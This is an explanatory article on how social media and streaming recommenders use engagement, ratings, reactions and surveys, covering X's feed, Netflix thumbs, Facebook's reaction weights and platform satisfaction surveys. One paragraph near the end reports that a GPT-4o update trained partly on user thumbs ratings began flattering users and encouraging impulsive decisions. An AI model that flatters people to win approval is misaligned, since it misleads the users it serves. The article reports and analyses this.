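The example shows that weights like these can favour posts that annoy people, but not that they do so in practice. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* with an audit, which examines a platform's behaviour from outside. They recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm had picked for each person, and covered the page so that they could not read the tweets in the meantime. The researchers also retrieved the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed.

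Participants then saw the roughly twenty tweets in random order. For each one, they said which emotions the author expressed, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. If they considered a tweet political, they also said where it fell between left and right, whether it showed hostility towards a political group, and how they felt about their own side and the other side after reading it.

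The comparison with the newest tweets matters because people who follow angry accounts will see angry tweets under any ranking. Since both sets reflect whom the person follows, differences between them are probably due to the algorithm. The table shows some of these differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the answers varied among the newest tweets. By the usual rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.8 a large one.

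| Algorithm's tweets compared with the newest ones | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger that the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger that the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The algorithm also picked tweets that were more partisan and more hostile to the other side, each by 0.24 standard deviations. After reading its political tweets, people felt worse about the other side (−0.17) and slightly better about their own (+0.08). Readers reported feeling happier after seeing the algorithm's tweets, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had expected happiness to rise and the other three emotions to fall, on the theory that a platform wants people to come back.

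Participants' overall preference for the algorithm's tweets was close to zero, at 0.06. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed than with the newest tweets first, so the algorithm was satisfying revealed preferences much better than stated ones. For political tweets the two conflicted, and participants said they wanted the tweets the algorithm picked less than the ones it had not picked. This counts against a possible defence of the algorithm, that people want angrier tweets than the accounts they follow usually post but have no setting to ask for them.

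The study's participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. They rated every tweet, including many they would ordinarily have scrolled past. Answering so many questions may have tired them, though the researchers excluded anyone who failed attention checks. Using the language model GPT-4 to rate the tweets' tone produced broadly the same results, so the findings about anger and hostility do not rest on the participants' impressions alone. The newest tweets are an imperfect baseline because, over the years, the algorithm influences which accounts people follow. If it had already led some participants to angrier accounts, the comparison would understate its effect.

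The audit captured single moments, so it can't show whether the effect on people's opinion of the other side lasts. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) assigned users to one feed or the other for seven weeks and studied their political attitudes.

### Comparing the feed with people's values

In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked people about their values, whereas Milli and colleagues had asked about individual tweets. They recruited 715 American users of X in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants filled in a questionnaire based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, which distinguishes 19 values, including tradition, caring and the preservation of nature. A browser extension collected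 their For You feed and their Following feed, which contains posts from the accounts they follow. A language model that the researchers had trained on human judgements then rated each post for the values it expressed.

The researchers used these ratings to estimate which values made a post from a followed account more likely to appear in For You. Expressing tradition, conformity to rules or the security of society raised a post's chances most, while expressing caring, dependability, the preservation of nature or concern for all people lowered them.

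The researchers then compared each person's ranking of the 19 values with the ranking that emerged from the feed. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, −1 means they are reversed, and 0 means they are unrelated. For posts from followed accounts, the average correlation was 0.30, so people tended to follow accounts that shared their values. For the values that For You amplified among those posts, it was −0.15, so the algorithm tended to favour posts expressing values that people cared about less.

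| Correlation with the person's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values that For You amplified | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Values in posts the person reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Values in posts the person liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Values in posts the person replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

In a second study with the same design, amplification was again about −0.20 for Democrats but slightly positive, at 0.04, for Republicans. The gap between the parties therefore seems reliable, but it is doubtful whether the feed works against Republicans' values at all. Democrats thought the feed matched their values less well than Republicans did, but both groups overestimated the match.

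The other rows of the table may explain the mismatch. Reposts and likes went to posts that fitted people's values, and replies did not. Epstein and colleagues propose that Democrats, who see a lot of content on X that conflicts with their values, argue with it, and that the algorithm then shows them more of it. The figures for reposts and likes don't support the broader claim in Stanford University's public summary, *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage*, that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. If Epstein and colleagues' explanation is right, the problem comes from replies, and a company could reduce it without giving up likes and reposts.

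Replies made up only 6.8% of the interactions that the researchers recorded, but they matter because of their weight. If the model's predictions are right on average, the points that an action adds across many posts equal its weight times the number of times people take it. Suppose that 6.8 of every 100 interactions are replies and, for simplicity, that the rest are likes. With the 2023 weights, the replies add 6.8 × 13.5 = 92 points and the likes add 93.2 × 0.5 = 47. With the August 2026 weights, the replies add 34 points, which is still a large share for such an infrequent action.

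Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that this explanation is a hypothesis. They observed people's feeds and behaviour but changed neither. The evidence on individual behaviour is also thin, consisting of 961 interactions by 149 people, of which only about 65 (6.8%) were replies. The researchers recorded these interactions in the 24 hours after they had collected the feeds, so the replies can't have shaped those feeds. The argument therefore assumes that participants had replied in much the same way before. The feeds may also have influenced the replies, because people can only reply to what they see. If that were the full explanation, however, likes and reposts would probably have been just as poorly matched, since people choose what to like and repost from the same feed.

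The party gap could also arise simply because the feed amplified tradition and the security of society, values that American conservatives tend to stress. An algorithm that favoured these values for everyone would suit Republicans better even if both groups replied in the same way. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes Epstein as saying that there may be more right-wing content on X overall, or that members of the two parties may react differently to posts they oppose. An experiment could separate these explanations by lowering the weight of replies for a random group of users and checking whether their feeds moved closer to their values, though only X can easily run it.

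### X changes the weight of replies

X did not answer 404 Media's request for comment when the study appeared in August 2026, but Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, responded in a post. He confirmed that the algorithm had once favoured replies and wrote that this was "no longer true". According to Bier, the reply predictor had been the largest source of ragebait (posts that provoke anger to attract attention), and the company had known that angry replies led people to see more of it. In July, X had given the predictor a "15x boost" for posts by a user's friends, which Bier said had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude.

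Bier's account is more direct evidence of the feedback loop than the study is, because X can see how people's feeds change after they reply. But Bier published no data, so outsiders can't check what caused the improvement or how large it was.

The published code also shows that the boost is smaller than "15x" suggests. As JOPR explains, X adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5, which quadruples it to 20. The boost applies only when the user and the author follow each other and the post is not a reply or a repost. If post A in the example above came from a mutual follower instead of a charity, its reply term would rise from 0.025 to 0.100 and its score from 0.066 to 0.141, putting it ahead of the politician's post at 0.119.

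But the politician's post keeps its score and falls in the ranking only if friends' posts overtake it. The change therefore does much less for people who use X to follow newspapers, scientists or charities that don't follow them back. It also boosts quarrels between friends as much as pleasant conversations.

Independent evidence of the effect is anecdotal. *Twitter Thoughts For You* reports that 37% of the first 300 items in one user's feed came from accounts the user followed, up from 27% before Bier announced a tweak to show people's posts to more of their mutual follows. This fits Bier's description, but it comes from a single account and does not measure anger. In Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*, a reporter who found the study's result unsurprising described their own feed as full of right-leaning troll accounts.

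X has kept adjusting how it treats replies. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by the commentator Mick on the early December release, reports that in November 2026 X added labels for posts that seem designed to make people reply, share or click. According to X's description of the reply label, predicted replies no longer count towards the rank of a post with that label. Mick could not confirm that this rule is in force because one switch is missing from the public code. Even if it is, the rule may catch posts that plainly fish for replies, such as those ending with "Agree or disagree?", but miss much of the problem, since a politician can enrage opponents just by stating a position.

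According to the same thread, the weight of "not interested" moved in several steps from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in December. Over the same period, the weight of a like rose from 0.5 to 0.708. A predicted "not interested" now counts for about 79 times as much as a predicted like, down from 86. But it counts for more than before relative to a reply to a friend's post, whose weight stayed at 20.

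### Ranking by what users say they want

A more thorough remedy would be to rank posts by what people say they want to see. Milli and colleagues simulated this with the answers they had collected. They scored each of a participant's roughly twenty tweets 1 if the person wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not. They then kept the ten highest-scoring tweets, breaking ties at random. Compared with Twitter's own selection, this feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, more happiness, and fewer partisan or hostile tweets.

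The drop in partisan tweets came almost entirely from removing tweets by the other side, and the drop in hostility almost entirely from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. The feed also did not differ significantly from Twitter's in how it made readers feel about the two groups. People who choose for themselves may end up with a calmer feed that challenges them less.

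A wish to appear virtuous might explain some of the survey answers but can't account for all of them, because participants who rejected other hostile tweets were quite willing to keep those aimed at their opponents. The preference for one's own side may be a considered one rather than an impulse. Milli and colleagues contrast this result with earlier research on Facebook, where ranking by engagement increased how much people saw from others of their own race or religion, and ranking by stated preference reduced it. Asking people what they want may correct biases they would reject on reflection, but not those they endorse.

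The pool had only twenty tweets, and the engagement algorithm had picked about half of them. Participants might have welcomed courteous tweets from the other side if there had been more to choose from. X has far more posts to draw on, so the narrowing could be weaker in a real feed. It could also be stronger, because a larger pool contains more posts that agree with the user.

Many tweets in the simulation had the same number of points. Instead of breaking these ties at random, the researchers put tweets without hostility towards a political group first. This greatly reduced hostile content without increasing the share of tweets from the reader's own side. But it also added the designer's judgement, not the user's, that hostility between parties is worth avoiding even when the reader doesn't mind it.

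Epstein has the same worry about feeds based on people's values, including those produced by the team's browser extension for re-ranking X. Epstein told 404 Media that a feed in which everything agrees with the user would be "a very scary and dark reality", and speculated that many people want to see a range of views, even if none of the 19 values on the questionnaire captures that wish. If so, part of the narrowing comes from how people are asked, because someone who is asked about one tweet at a time can reject every opposing tweet and still want some opposing views in the feed as a whole.

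A company might also hesitate to use stated preferences because doing so could reduce the time people spend on its service. Some evidence suggests that engagement need not fall much. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment in which moving hostile political posts down people's Twitter feeds did not reduce how much they liked and shared posts. A harder problem is that survey answers are much scarcer than likes and replies.

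## Stars, thumbs and emoji reactions at Netflix and Facebook

Netflix once collected far more stated preferences than any survey could. At one point it held more than 10 billion ratings on a five-star scale, and over half of its members had rated more than 50 titles, according to Variety's report on a 2017 press briefing. When Netflix mainly mailed DVDs, it could not see what people watched, so a rating was also its best evidence that a member had seen a film. It treated recommendation as predicting how many stars a member would give a film. In 2006 it offered a million dollars to the first team that could cut its prediction error by 10%, and it paid the prize in 2009.

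### Predicting the missing stars

Picture a table with a row for each member and a column for each film. Most cells are empty, because even a keen member has rated only a small part of the catalogue, and the recommender has to fill them in. Netflix's system, as the company described it in 2015, relied on a technique called matrix factorisation, according to *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025). A common version predicts the rating that member u will give film i as

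prediction(u, i) = m + b(u) + c(i) + x(u) · y(i)

Here m is the average of all ratings, b(u) is how far this member tends to rate above or below it, and c(i) is the same for the film. The last term multiplies a list of numbers for the member by a list for the film, as in the television model of Hu and colleagues, and captures how well the two match. Training looks for the values that minimise

Σ (r(u, i) − prediction(u, i))²

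where r(u, i) is the actual rating, usually with a penalty for large numbers. Unlike the sum in the television model, this one covers only the ratings that members have given.

Suppose the average rating is 3.6, a strict member rates 0.4 below average and a film gets 0.5 above average. If multiplying their lists together gives 0.6, the predicted rating is 3.6 − 0.4 + 0.5 + 0.6 = 4.3 stars. The squared error would be 0.09 if the member gave the film 4 stars and 5.29 if they gave it 2. Because errors are squared, one two-star error adds as much to the total squared error as four one-star errors, so large errors influence training most.

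Members can use star ratings to show dislike, which viewing records mostly don't capture. Without ratings, a system that learns only from viewing can't distinguish a film someone finished and hated from one they finished and loved. Members can also rate films they saw in a cinema or on another service, which Netflix's viewing data doesn't include.

### Three faults of star ratings

People mostly rate what they have chosen to watch, and they choose things they expect to like. In 2007, Marlin, Zemel and colleagues asked users of an online radio service to rate songs picked at random. These songs got much lower ratings than the ones users had picked for themselves, and many users said their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it. A model can therefore predict existing ratings well and still greatly overestimate how much users would like the items they haven't rated. If only horror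 fans rate horror films, for example, the films' average ratings will be high because people who avoid the genre haven't left any low ones.

People also change their answers. When Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver had participants rate the same films more than once in 2009, the typical difference between ratings (the root mean square) was 0.56 to 0.82 stars. Both ratings contain noise, so dividing by √2 gives the error that would remain even if a system knew each person's average opinion perfectly, about 0.4 to 0.6 stars. The team that won Netflix's prize had an error of 0.86 stars by the same measure. If Netflix's members were about as inconsistent as these participants, between a fifth and almost half of the winners' squared error was noise that no model could remove.

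Netflix's main problem with star ratings was that members gave high ratings to things they seldom watched. They rated documentaries higher than silly films but watched the silly films more often. Todd Yellin, then Netflix's vice president of product, contrasted a five-star documentary about unrest in Ukraine with a three-star Adam Sandler comedy, according to Tubefilter's *Netflix Officially Ditches Its Star Ratings* (2017). He told reporters that Netflix had made ratings less important "because the implicit signal of your behavior is more important".

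Yellin's example leaves open whether ratings or plays are more reliable. Both can be accurate, since a rating records how good someone found a film and a play records what they felt like watching that evening. A member may be very glad to have seen the documentary, but want another like it once a month and something undemanding on most other nights. The gap could also come from members who rate what they think they ought to admire. Or it could come from the impulsive viewing that Kleinberg and colleagues describe, in which case Netflix moved towards the less reliable signal. Past plays are the natural choice if the aim is to predict the next play, but that aim assumes the next play is what the member wants help with.

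### From stars to thumbs

Netflix replaced the stars with a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down in April 2017. Netflix's *Goodbye Stars, Hello Thumbs* gives confusion as the main reason. On shopping and review sites, a star rating feeds into a public average, and people write reviews partly to help others. On Netflix, the stars next to a title were a prediction for the individual member, and members' own ratings were used to personalise their suggestions. Many members did not understand this. A Netflix representative told Quartz that people intuitively understand that they are teaching the service what they like when they use thumbs.

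Netflix had tested thumbs on hundreds of thousands of members in 2016, and they produced three times as many ratings as stars. It kept the old star ratings as data for its recommendations. Next to each title it now showed a "% Match", its estimate of how well the title suited the member, and left the number out when it was below 50%. A thumbs-down removed the title from the member's homepage, although they could still search for it.

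A thumb carries less information than a star rating, but Netflix received three times as many thumbs. A rating on a five-star scale can carry at most log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits and a thumb at most 1 bit, so three thumbs can carry up to 3 bits. People don't use all the options equally often, which lowers both figures. If 80% of thumbs point up, each carries about 0.7 bits and three carry about 2.2. By this measure, Netflix got roughly as much information as before. The thumbs may have been more useful in practice, since much of the difference between three and four stars was noise, and three thumbs can cover three different titles. Netflix would have gained most if the extra thumbs came from members who had never rated anything, but the 200% figure doesn't distinguish them from people who already rated a lot. It also doesn't show that the recommendations improved.

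Switching from stars to thumbs lost detail mostly in the middle and at the top of the scale. Someone who found a film pleasant but forgettable could no longer give it three stars. They had to give it a thumbs-up, remove it from their homepage with a thumbs-down, or leave it unrated. A film they quite liked got the same thumbs-up as their favourite.

Netflix restored part of this detail in April 2022 by adding a double thumbs-up for titles that members love. The company had learned that members' feelings went beyond like and dislike, according to its announcement, *Double the Thumbs For Even Better Recommendations*. A single thumbs-up would lead to similar recommendations and a double one to more specific ones. A member who loved the period drama *Bridgerton*, for example, might see more from its cast or its production company. Frankel's *Netflix Adds Double Thumbs-Up to Content Recommendation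 Game* describes the change as a step back towards the old stars. Christine Doig-Cardet, a director of product innovation at Netflix, said that the double thumbs-up had no fixed weight and was one more input to the recommendations, according to Hypebeast's *Netflix Adds a 'Two Thumbs Up' Rating Button*.

### How Netflix uses thumbs now

The buttons now read "Not for me", "I like this" and "Love this!", which describe fit and enjoyment more than quality. Netflix's *How to rate TV shows and movies* explains that a member's suggestions also depend on the ratings of people with similar tastes, and that the titles with the most positive ratings get a "Most Liked" label. Thumbs therefore serve to some extent as a public rating, as members once wrongly thought their stars did.

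Inside the recommender, thumbs help define what counts as a successful recommendation. Netflix wants members to stay subscribed, but whether someone renews says little about any single suggestion. Pan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Recommending for Long-Term Member Satisfaction at Netflix*, describe training on a "proxy reward" instead, a score that the system calculates from what the member did with the recommended title:

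reward(u, i) = f(play, completion, thumb)

Many members finish a series without rating it, so Netflix predicts the missing thumb rating. In an example with invented numbers, the reward is 0.2 for a play, 0.3 for finishing and 0.5 for a thumbs-up, and two members finish the same series without rating it. If the system counts a missing rating as zero, both recommendations score 0.5. If a model instead predicts an 80% chance of a thumbs-up for one member and 20% for the other, the recommendations score 0.9 and 0.6.

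In this way, a few ratings can inform the system about many viewers who don't rate. But Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the model can only infer the missing thumbs from behaviour and other data it already has. If people who rate differ from those who don't in ways the data don't capture, the predictions will be wrong for the majority who don't rate. The overall reward is also still a proxy for longer-term satisfaction. Pan and colleagues report that improved models often scored better on past data but then produced flat or even worse results in live experiments that measured longer-term satisfaction.

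Netflix still uses thumbs in its newest designs. *GenRec* (Li, Houthooft and colleagues, 2026) describes a ranker built on a large language model, which the company tested on about 10% of its traffic for four weeks. The ranker's input is a member's history written out as text. Longer text takes more computation, so the engineers compressed binge-watching into summaries and dropped very short plays, but kept thumbs-up events and long plays in detail. Strong ratings also serve as positive examples in training.

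In *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026) show how thumbs can also measure whether a recommender has improved. For 60 days in early 2025, Netflix froze the algorithm for some of 8.6 million subscribers and gave the rest every update, including changes to how much plays, viewing time and thumbs counted in training. Members with the updates played 1.2% more distinct titles and gave 0.57% more positive thumbs than the others. However, a slightly smaller share of their plays received a positive thumb, while the ratio of positive to negative thumbs did not change. The researchers suggest that better recommendations led people to try titles they would otherwise have skipped, which were a little less satisfying on average.

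This data also still has the selection problem. Netflix prompts members to rate a title only after they have played it for long enough, so it does not prompt those who give up after a few minutes, who probably disliked it the most.

### Facebook's reactions as a ranking signal

Netflix users give a thumb privately to inform the recommender, while Facebook users react to posts mainly to communicate with other people. In 2016 Facebook added "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry" to the like button. People who tap "angry" may want quite different things from their feeds, since one might be siding with a friend who has been treated badly, another condemning a politician in the news, and another telling the author that the post itself is offensive.

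Facebook nevertheless counted every reaction in a post's favour. In the Washington Post article *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, Merrill and Oremus (2021) traced the reactions' weights through internal Facebook documents. The table gives the weights in likes, so a reaction with a weight of 5 counted as much as five likes.

| Date | Angry | Love and sad | Haha and wow |
|---|---|---|---|
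| 2017 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020, before September | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| September 2020 | 0 | 2 | not reported |

Facebook reasoned that picking an emoji took an extra step and so showed that a post had made a stronger impression. It also had a commercial motive. People were posting and talking to each other less, and the company habitually gave new features high weights to encourage people to use them. In public it said only that reactions counted "a little more than likes". Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, once advised users to tap "angry" to show they disliked something, which would have led Facebook to show them more of it.

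Suppose a user has a 12% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 1% chance of reacting to it with "love". The same user has a 4% chance of liking a misleading story about a politician and a 3% chance of reacting with "angry". With the 2017 weights, the photo scores 0.12 + 0.05 = 0.17 and the story 0.04 + 0.15 = 0.19, so the story ranks higher. With the September 2020 weights, the photo scores 0.14 and the story 0.04.

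Facebook's data scientists found in 2019 that angry reactions were much more frequent on low-quality political news, toxic posts and misinformation about politics and health. The Wall Street Journal (2021) reported that company researchers had also found publishers and political parties shifting their posts towards outrage, because it drew the comments and reactions that brought success on Facebook. An incorrect inference about what users wanted had thus given publishers and parties an incentive to write such posts.

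Critics thought that the Post had exaggerated the role of anger. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* retold the story as one of engineers who had to choose weights for new signals and gave more to those that expressed stronger feelings. Reason (2021) pointed out that "love" had the same weight as "angry" and was far more common, with 11 billion clicks a week against 429 million, so it added about 25 times as much to scores across Facebook. The objection is fair for the site as a whole, and the equal weights show that the formula did not single out anger. But a feed ranks posts against each other, and angry reactions were concentrated on certain kinds of posts, so they could raise those posts' rankings substantially despite being a tiny share of all reactions.

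### Cutting the weight of "angry"

Facebook did not fix the problem quickly after learning about it. In April 2019 it began to demote posts with a disproportionate number of angry reactions, though the documents don't show what effect this had. Demotions could fail because scores had no upper limit. An average post scored a few hundred points, but a few posts reached a billion, and halving a score that high would still leave the post at the top of the feed.

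Later that year, employees proposed giving different reactions different weights, which was much easier than building software to recognise toxic comments. The company dropped the plan at the last minute because it was reluctant to treat some emotions as better than others. In support of this position, staff pointed out that anger is a core human emotion and that posts which provoke it may be essential to protests against corrupt governments. Giving the angry reaction no weight also discounts people's anger at genuine injustice.

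Facebook was finally persuaded by a finding that users consistently disliked getting angry reactions on their own posts, whether from friends or strangers. It cut the weight of all reactions to 1.5 in 2020 and the weight of "angry" to zero that September. According to Merrill and Oremus, company data scientists found that people then saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were as active on Facebook as before, but the report does not give the sizes of these effects. Some of the improvement could have come from other weight changes Facebook made around the same time, including to one-character comments, which had each counted as much as 15 likes. Still, the stable activity weakens the original case for the high weight, which was that it kept people engaged.

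### Buttons with a social purpose

Stray and colleagues propose combining messages to friends with instructions to the recommender more carefully, although Facebook's experience might suggest keeping the two apart. People who ignore a recommender's controls often don't know about them or see no point in the effort. But people do react to each other's posts, and Facebook's users clicked "like" 63 billion times a week. A button could therefore send a social message, which gives people a reason to press it, and also tell the system about something they value. Stray and colleagues give the examples of LinkedIn's "Insightful" reaction, Facebook's "Care" emoji and a proposed "Respect" button for comments.

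The word on a button affects how people use it. It is awkward to "like" a political opponent's comment, even when you respect the argument. In an experiment that Stroud, Muddiman and Scacco published in 2017, readers of news comments were more willing to press "Respect" than "Like" on views they opposed. A recommender that counted respect could in principle find good arguments from the other side that would rank low if it counted likes.

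The angry reaction was also a dual-purpose button, so combining the two functions does not guarantee success. "Insightful" has the advantage that its social meaning is close to what the system infers, since someone who sincerely praises a post for its insight probably finds such posts worthwhile. With "angry", Facebook had to infer "show me more" from "this makes me furious". "Care" falls between the two. Someone who comforts a bereaved friend surely wanted to see the news but may not want a feed full of bereavements, so the system would do better to infer an interest in the friend than in the subject.

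People may use even a well-named button insincerely, because others can see who pressed it. An employee may mark every post by their manager "Insightful" to flatter them. Authors will also write to attract whichever reaction brings them readers, as publishers on Facebook did with outrage, and posts that only sound profound could come to receive as much praise as good ones. A company that adopts such a button would need to keep checking what users mean by it, for instance by privately asking a sample of them whether the posts they marked "Insightful" had been worth their time.

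### Thumbs in the training of ChatGPT

A private rating also becomes risky when a system learns to produce whatever earns a good one. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, days after releasing it, because the model had begun to flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training. The company considered the ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but it found that they can favour agreeable answers. It believed that the ratings and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, though it called this an early assessment and did not isolate the effect of the ratings. Some expert testers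 had felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI went ahead because users in a small live test seemed to like the model, but it judges such tests partly by the same thumbs ratings.

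## Satisfaction surveys at YouTube and Facebook

Unlike thumb ratings and reactions, surveys let a platform choose whom to ask, which item to ask about and how to word the question. This means the platform can also learn about videos that people watched without reacting. Most people ignore the question, so YouTube and Facebook use the answers they get to train models that predict how everyone else would have answered.

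### What the two companies ask

YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video they have watched from one to five stars. Viewers who give any rating other than three stars also say why, for instance that the video was inspirational. YouTube explained in a 2021 blog post on its recommendations that only time spent on videos rated four or five stars counts as "valued watchtime". If a viewer finishes a video and gives it three stars, the time counts toward watch time but not valued watchtime.

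The answers also help YouTube interpret behaviour. If someone shares every video they watch, including those they rate one or two stars, the system gives their shares little weight. YouTube's current help page still lists satisfaction surveys among its main signals. The 2021 post does not report the response rate or how much the surveys changed what people see.

In 2016, Facebook was asking tens of thousands of people a day to rate stories from one to five stars in answer to the question "how much did you want to see this story in your ...", according to *Using Qualitative Feedback to Show Relevant Stories* (Zhang and Chen, 2016). Facebook then began to rank stories by predicting both whether a person would want to see a story near the top of their feed and whether they would click, like, comment on or share it. Publishers whose stories drew more clicks than people's ratings justified could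 expect to lose traffic.

In 2019 the question became "Is this post worth your time?" *Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal* (Sethuraman, Vallmitjana and Levin, 2019) explained that Facebook first used the answers to rank links and, a few months later, photos and videos. Facebook also asked people to list their closest friends, and looked for behaviour that set those friends apart, such as checking in at the same places. *Incorporating More Feedback Into News Feed Ranking* (Gupta, 2021) announced tests of further questions, including whether a post was inspirational and whether people wanted more or fewer posts about topics such as cooking or politics.

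Meta asks people watching Reels, Facebook's short videos, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" They answer on a scale from 1 to 5. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports that the survey, shown in randomly chosen viewing sessions, collects thousands of answers a day. According to those answers, only 48.3% of the videos that Meta's earlier rules identified as matching a person's interests did so. A model trained on the answers raised this to 63.2%, and raised the share of all matching videos that were identified from 45.4% to 66.1%.

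In a test with over 10 million users, Meta found that using the model in ranking raised the number of high survey ratings by 5.4% and cut low ones by 6.84%. Total engagement rose by 5.2%.

### From a few answers to a score for every video

The short-video app Kuaishou asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" on about 0.5% of views, and fewer than 2% of these questions get a response, according to figures it published in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026). That is at most about one answer for every 10,000 views, whereas every view produces a watch time.

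Platforms fill this gap with a model, as Netflix does for missing thumbs. Engineers usually start by reducing the answers to two groups. Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Retentive Relevance*, who work at Meta, counted the top two of five options as favourable and the bottom two as unfavourable, and dropped the neutral answers because including them made the model less accurate. The model then estimates q(u, i), the probability that user u would answer favourably about item i. Its inputs include the topic of the video, how often the user engages with posts, and the main ranking system's own predictions of likes and other actions. Training looks for the version of the model that minimises

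−Σ w(u, i) · [s(u, i) · log q(u, i) + (1 − s(u, i)) · log(1 − q(u, i))]

Here s(u, i) is 1 for a favourable answer and 0 for an unfavourable one, and the sum runs over the answers the platform has received. The weight w(u, i) sets how much each answer counts. Since the inputs exist for every user and video, the trained model can estimate q even for pairs with no survey answer.

Next, the platform adds the prediction to the ranking score. TikTok includes the predicted answers in the usual weighted sum, as Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *USM*, describe. Bakhshi and colleagues changed a score only when the model was fairly sure:

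- If q is above 0.76, the video gains a fixed bonus, α.
- If q is below 0.38, the video loses β · (0.38 − q).
- Between the two thresholds, the score stays the same.

They set the upper threshold so that about 80% of the videos above it would deserve the bonus. They accepted a lower share, 60%, for demotions, and a video just below the lower threshold loses almost nothing. The example below uses their thresholds, invented scores, α = 0.1 and β = 0.5.

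| Video | Score from engagement | q | Adjustment | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prank with a disappointing payoff | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.09 | 0.51 |
| Celebrity gossip | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Repair guide | 0.50 | 0.80 | +0.10 | 0.60 |

The adjustments reverse the order. Whether the new order is better depends on how accurate q is, so the platform has to compare its predictions with survey responses it left out of the training data, as YouTube does.

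Such a check covers only the videos that the old ranking showed. Once q affects the ranking, the videos that rise will include many that the model overrates, and earlier answers may not reveal this. The platform therefore also needs fresh answers from people who see the new feed, to compare with those from a control group. Meta's 5.4% rise in high ratings is a result of this kind.

### Correcting for who replies

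People who answer surveys differ from those who don't. Suppose that a platform shows its 50,000 questions to equal numbers of frequent and occasional users. The frequent users are four times as likely to reply, and they are also happier with what they see. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Questions shown | Answers | Reply rate | Satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent users | 25,000 | 800 | 3.2% | 640 (80%) |
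| Occasional users | 25,000 | 200 | 0.8% | 100 (50%) |
| Total | 50,000 | 1,000 | 2% | 740 (74%) |

The raw figure of 74% is too high, because four fifths of the answers come from the happier half of the sample. To correct it, the platform divides 1 by the reply rate and uses the result as each answer's weight. A frequent user's answer gets a weight of 1/0.032 = 31.25 and an occasional user's 1/0.008 = 125, so each answer stands for the number of questions it took to get it. The weighted share of satisfied users is then

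(640 × 31.25 + 100 × 125)/(800 × 31.25 + 200 × 125) = 32,500/50,000 = 65%

This is the average of 80% and 50%, as it should be for two groups of equal size. The training formula uses the same weights, so that the model does not learn mainly from frequent users. The correction makes the estimate less precise, since half of its weight now comes from 200 answers. The 1,000 weighted answers give about the same precision as 640 equally weighted ones, by a standard formula, (Σw)²/Σw².

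A platform estimates a separate reply rate for each user and video. Yu and colleagues trained a second model to predict who would submit an answer, and found that the number of surveys a user had answered before was one of its most useful inputs. Weighting improved TikTok's predictions most clearly for people who seldom reply. For the quarter of users least likely to answer, the chance that the model would predict more dislike for a disliked video than for another video rose from 71% to 86%. But the researchers could only test this on people in that quarter who did answer.

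The weights also can't correct for differences in response rate within a group. Suppose that only 10,000 of the 25,000 occasional users in the example were satisfied, and that 1% of them replied, compared with two thirds of 1% of the 15,000 dissatisfied users. The platform would again receive 100 satisfied and 100 dissatisfied answers, so it couldn't tell the two situations apart from the answers. It would still calculate 65% overall, although the true figure would be 60%.

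*User Sentiment as a Success Metric* (2019) points out that randomly assigning people to feeds doesn't remove the problem either, because people can still choose not to answer. For example, if a better feed left satisfied viewers too absorbed to reply, the average rating could fall even though satisfaction rose.

Surveys miss people who decline to answer, but their design can also keep some people from being asked. Kuaishou asks its question only after someone has watched for seven seconds or reached the middle of the video, so that the answer reflects a real impression. This excludes people who swipe away at once, much as Netflix's prompts miss those who give up on a film early. Bakhshi and colleagues avoided this by also asking about videos that people had skipped.

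### Wording and flattering answers

Small changes in a question can change what a platform learns. Cunningham and colleagues report that workshop participants considered "worth your time" a low bar because it barely separates somewhat worthwhile videos from very worthwhile ones. To spread out the favourable answers, YouTube at one point offered "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding".

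Bakhshi and colleagues compared three survey questions on a Meta video feed in 18 countries, with roughly 59,000 to 76,000 answers to each. They asked users whether a video was worth their time, how well it matched their interests, and how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like it. Users' average answers about returning had a correlation of 0.63 with their answers about time and 0.58 with those about interests. Intention to return correlated more strongly with time well spent for videos about learning or do-it-yourself projects, and with interests for videos about celebrities or fashion. The choice of question therefore affects which kinds of video do well.

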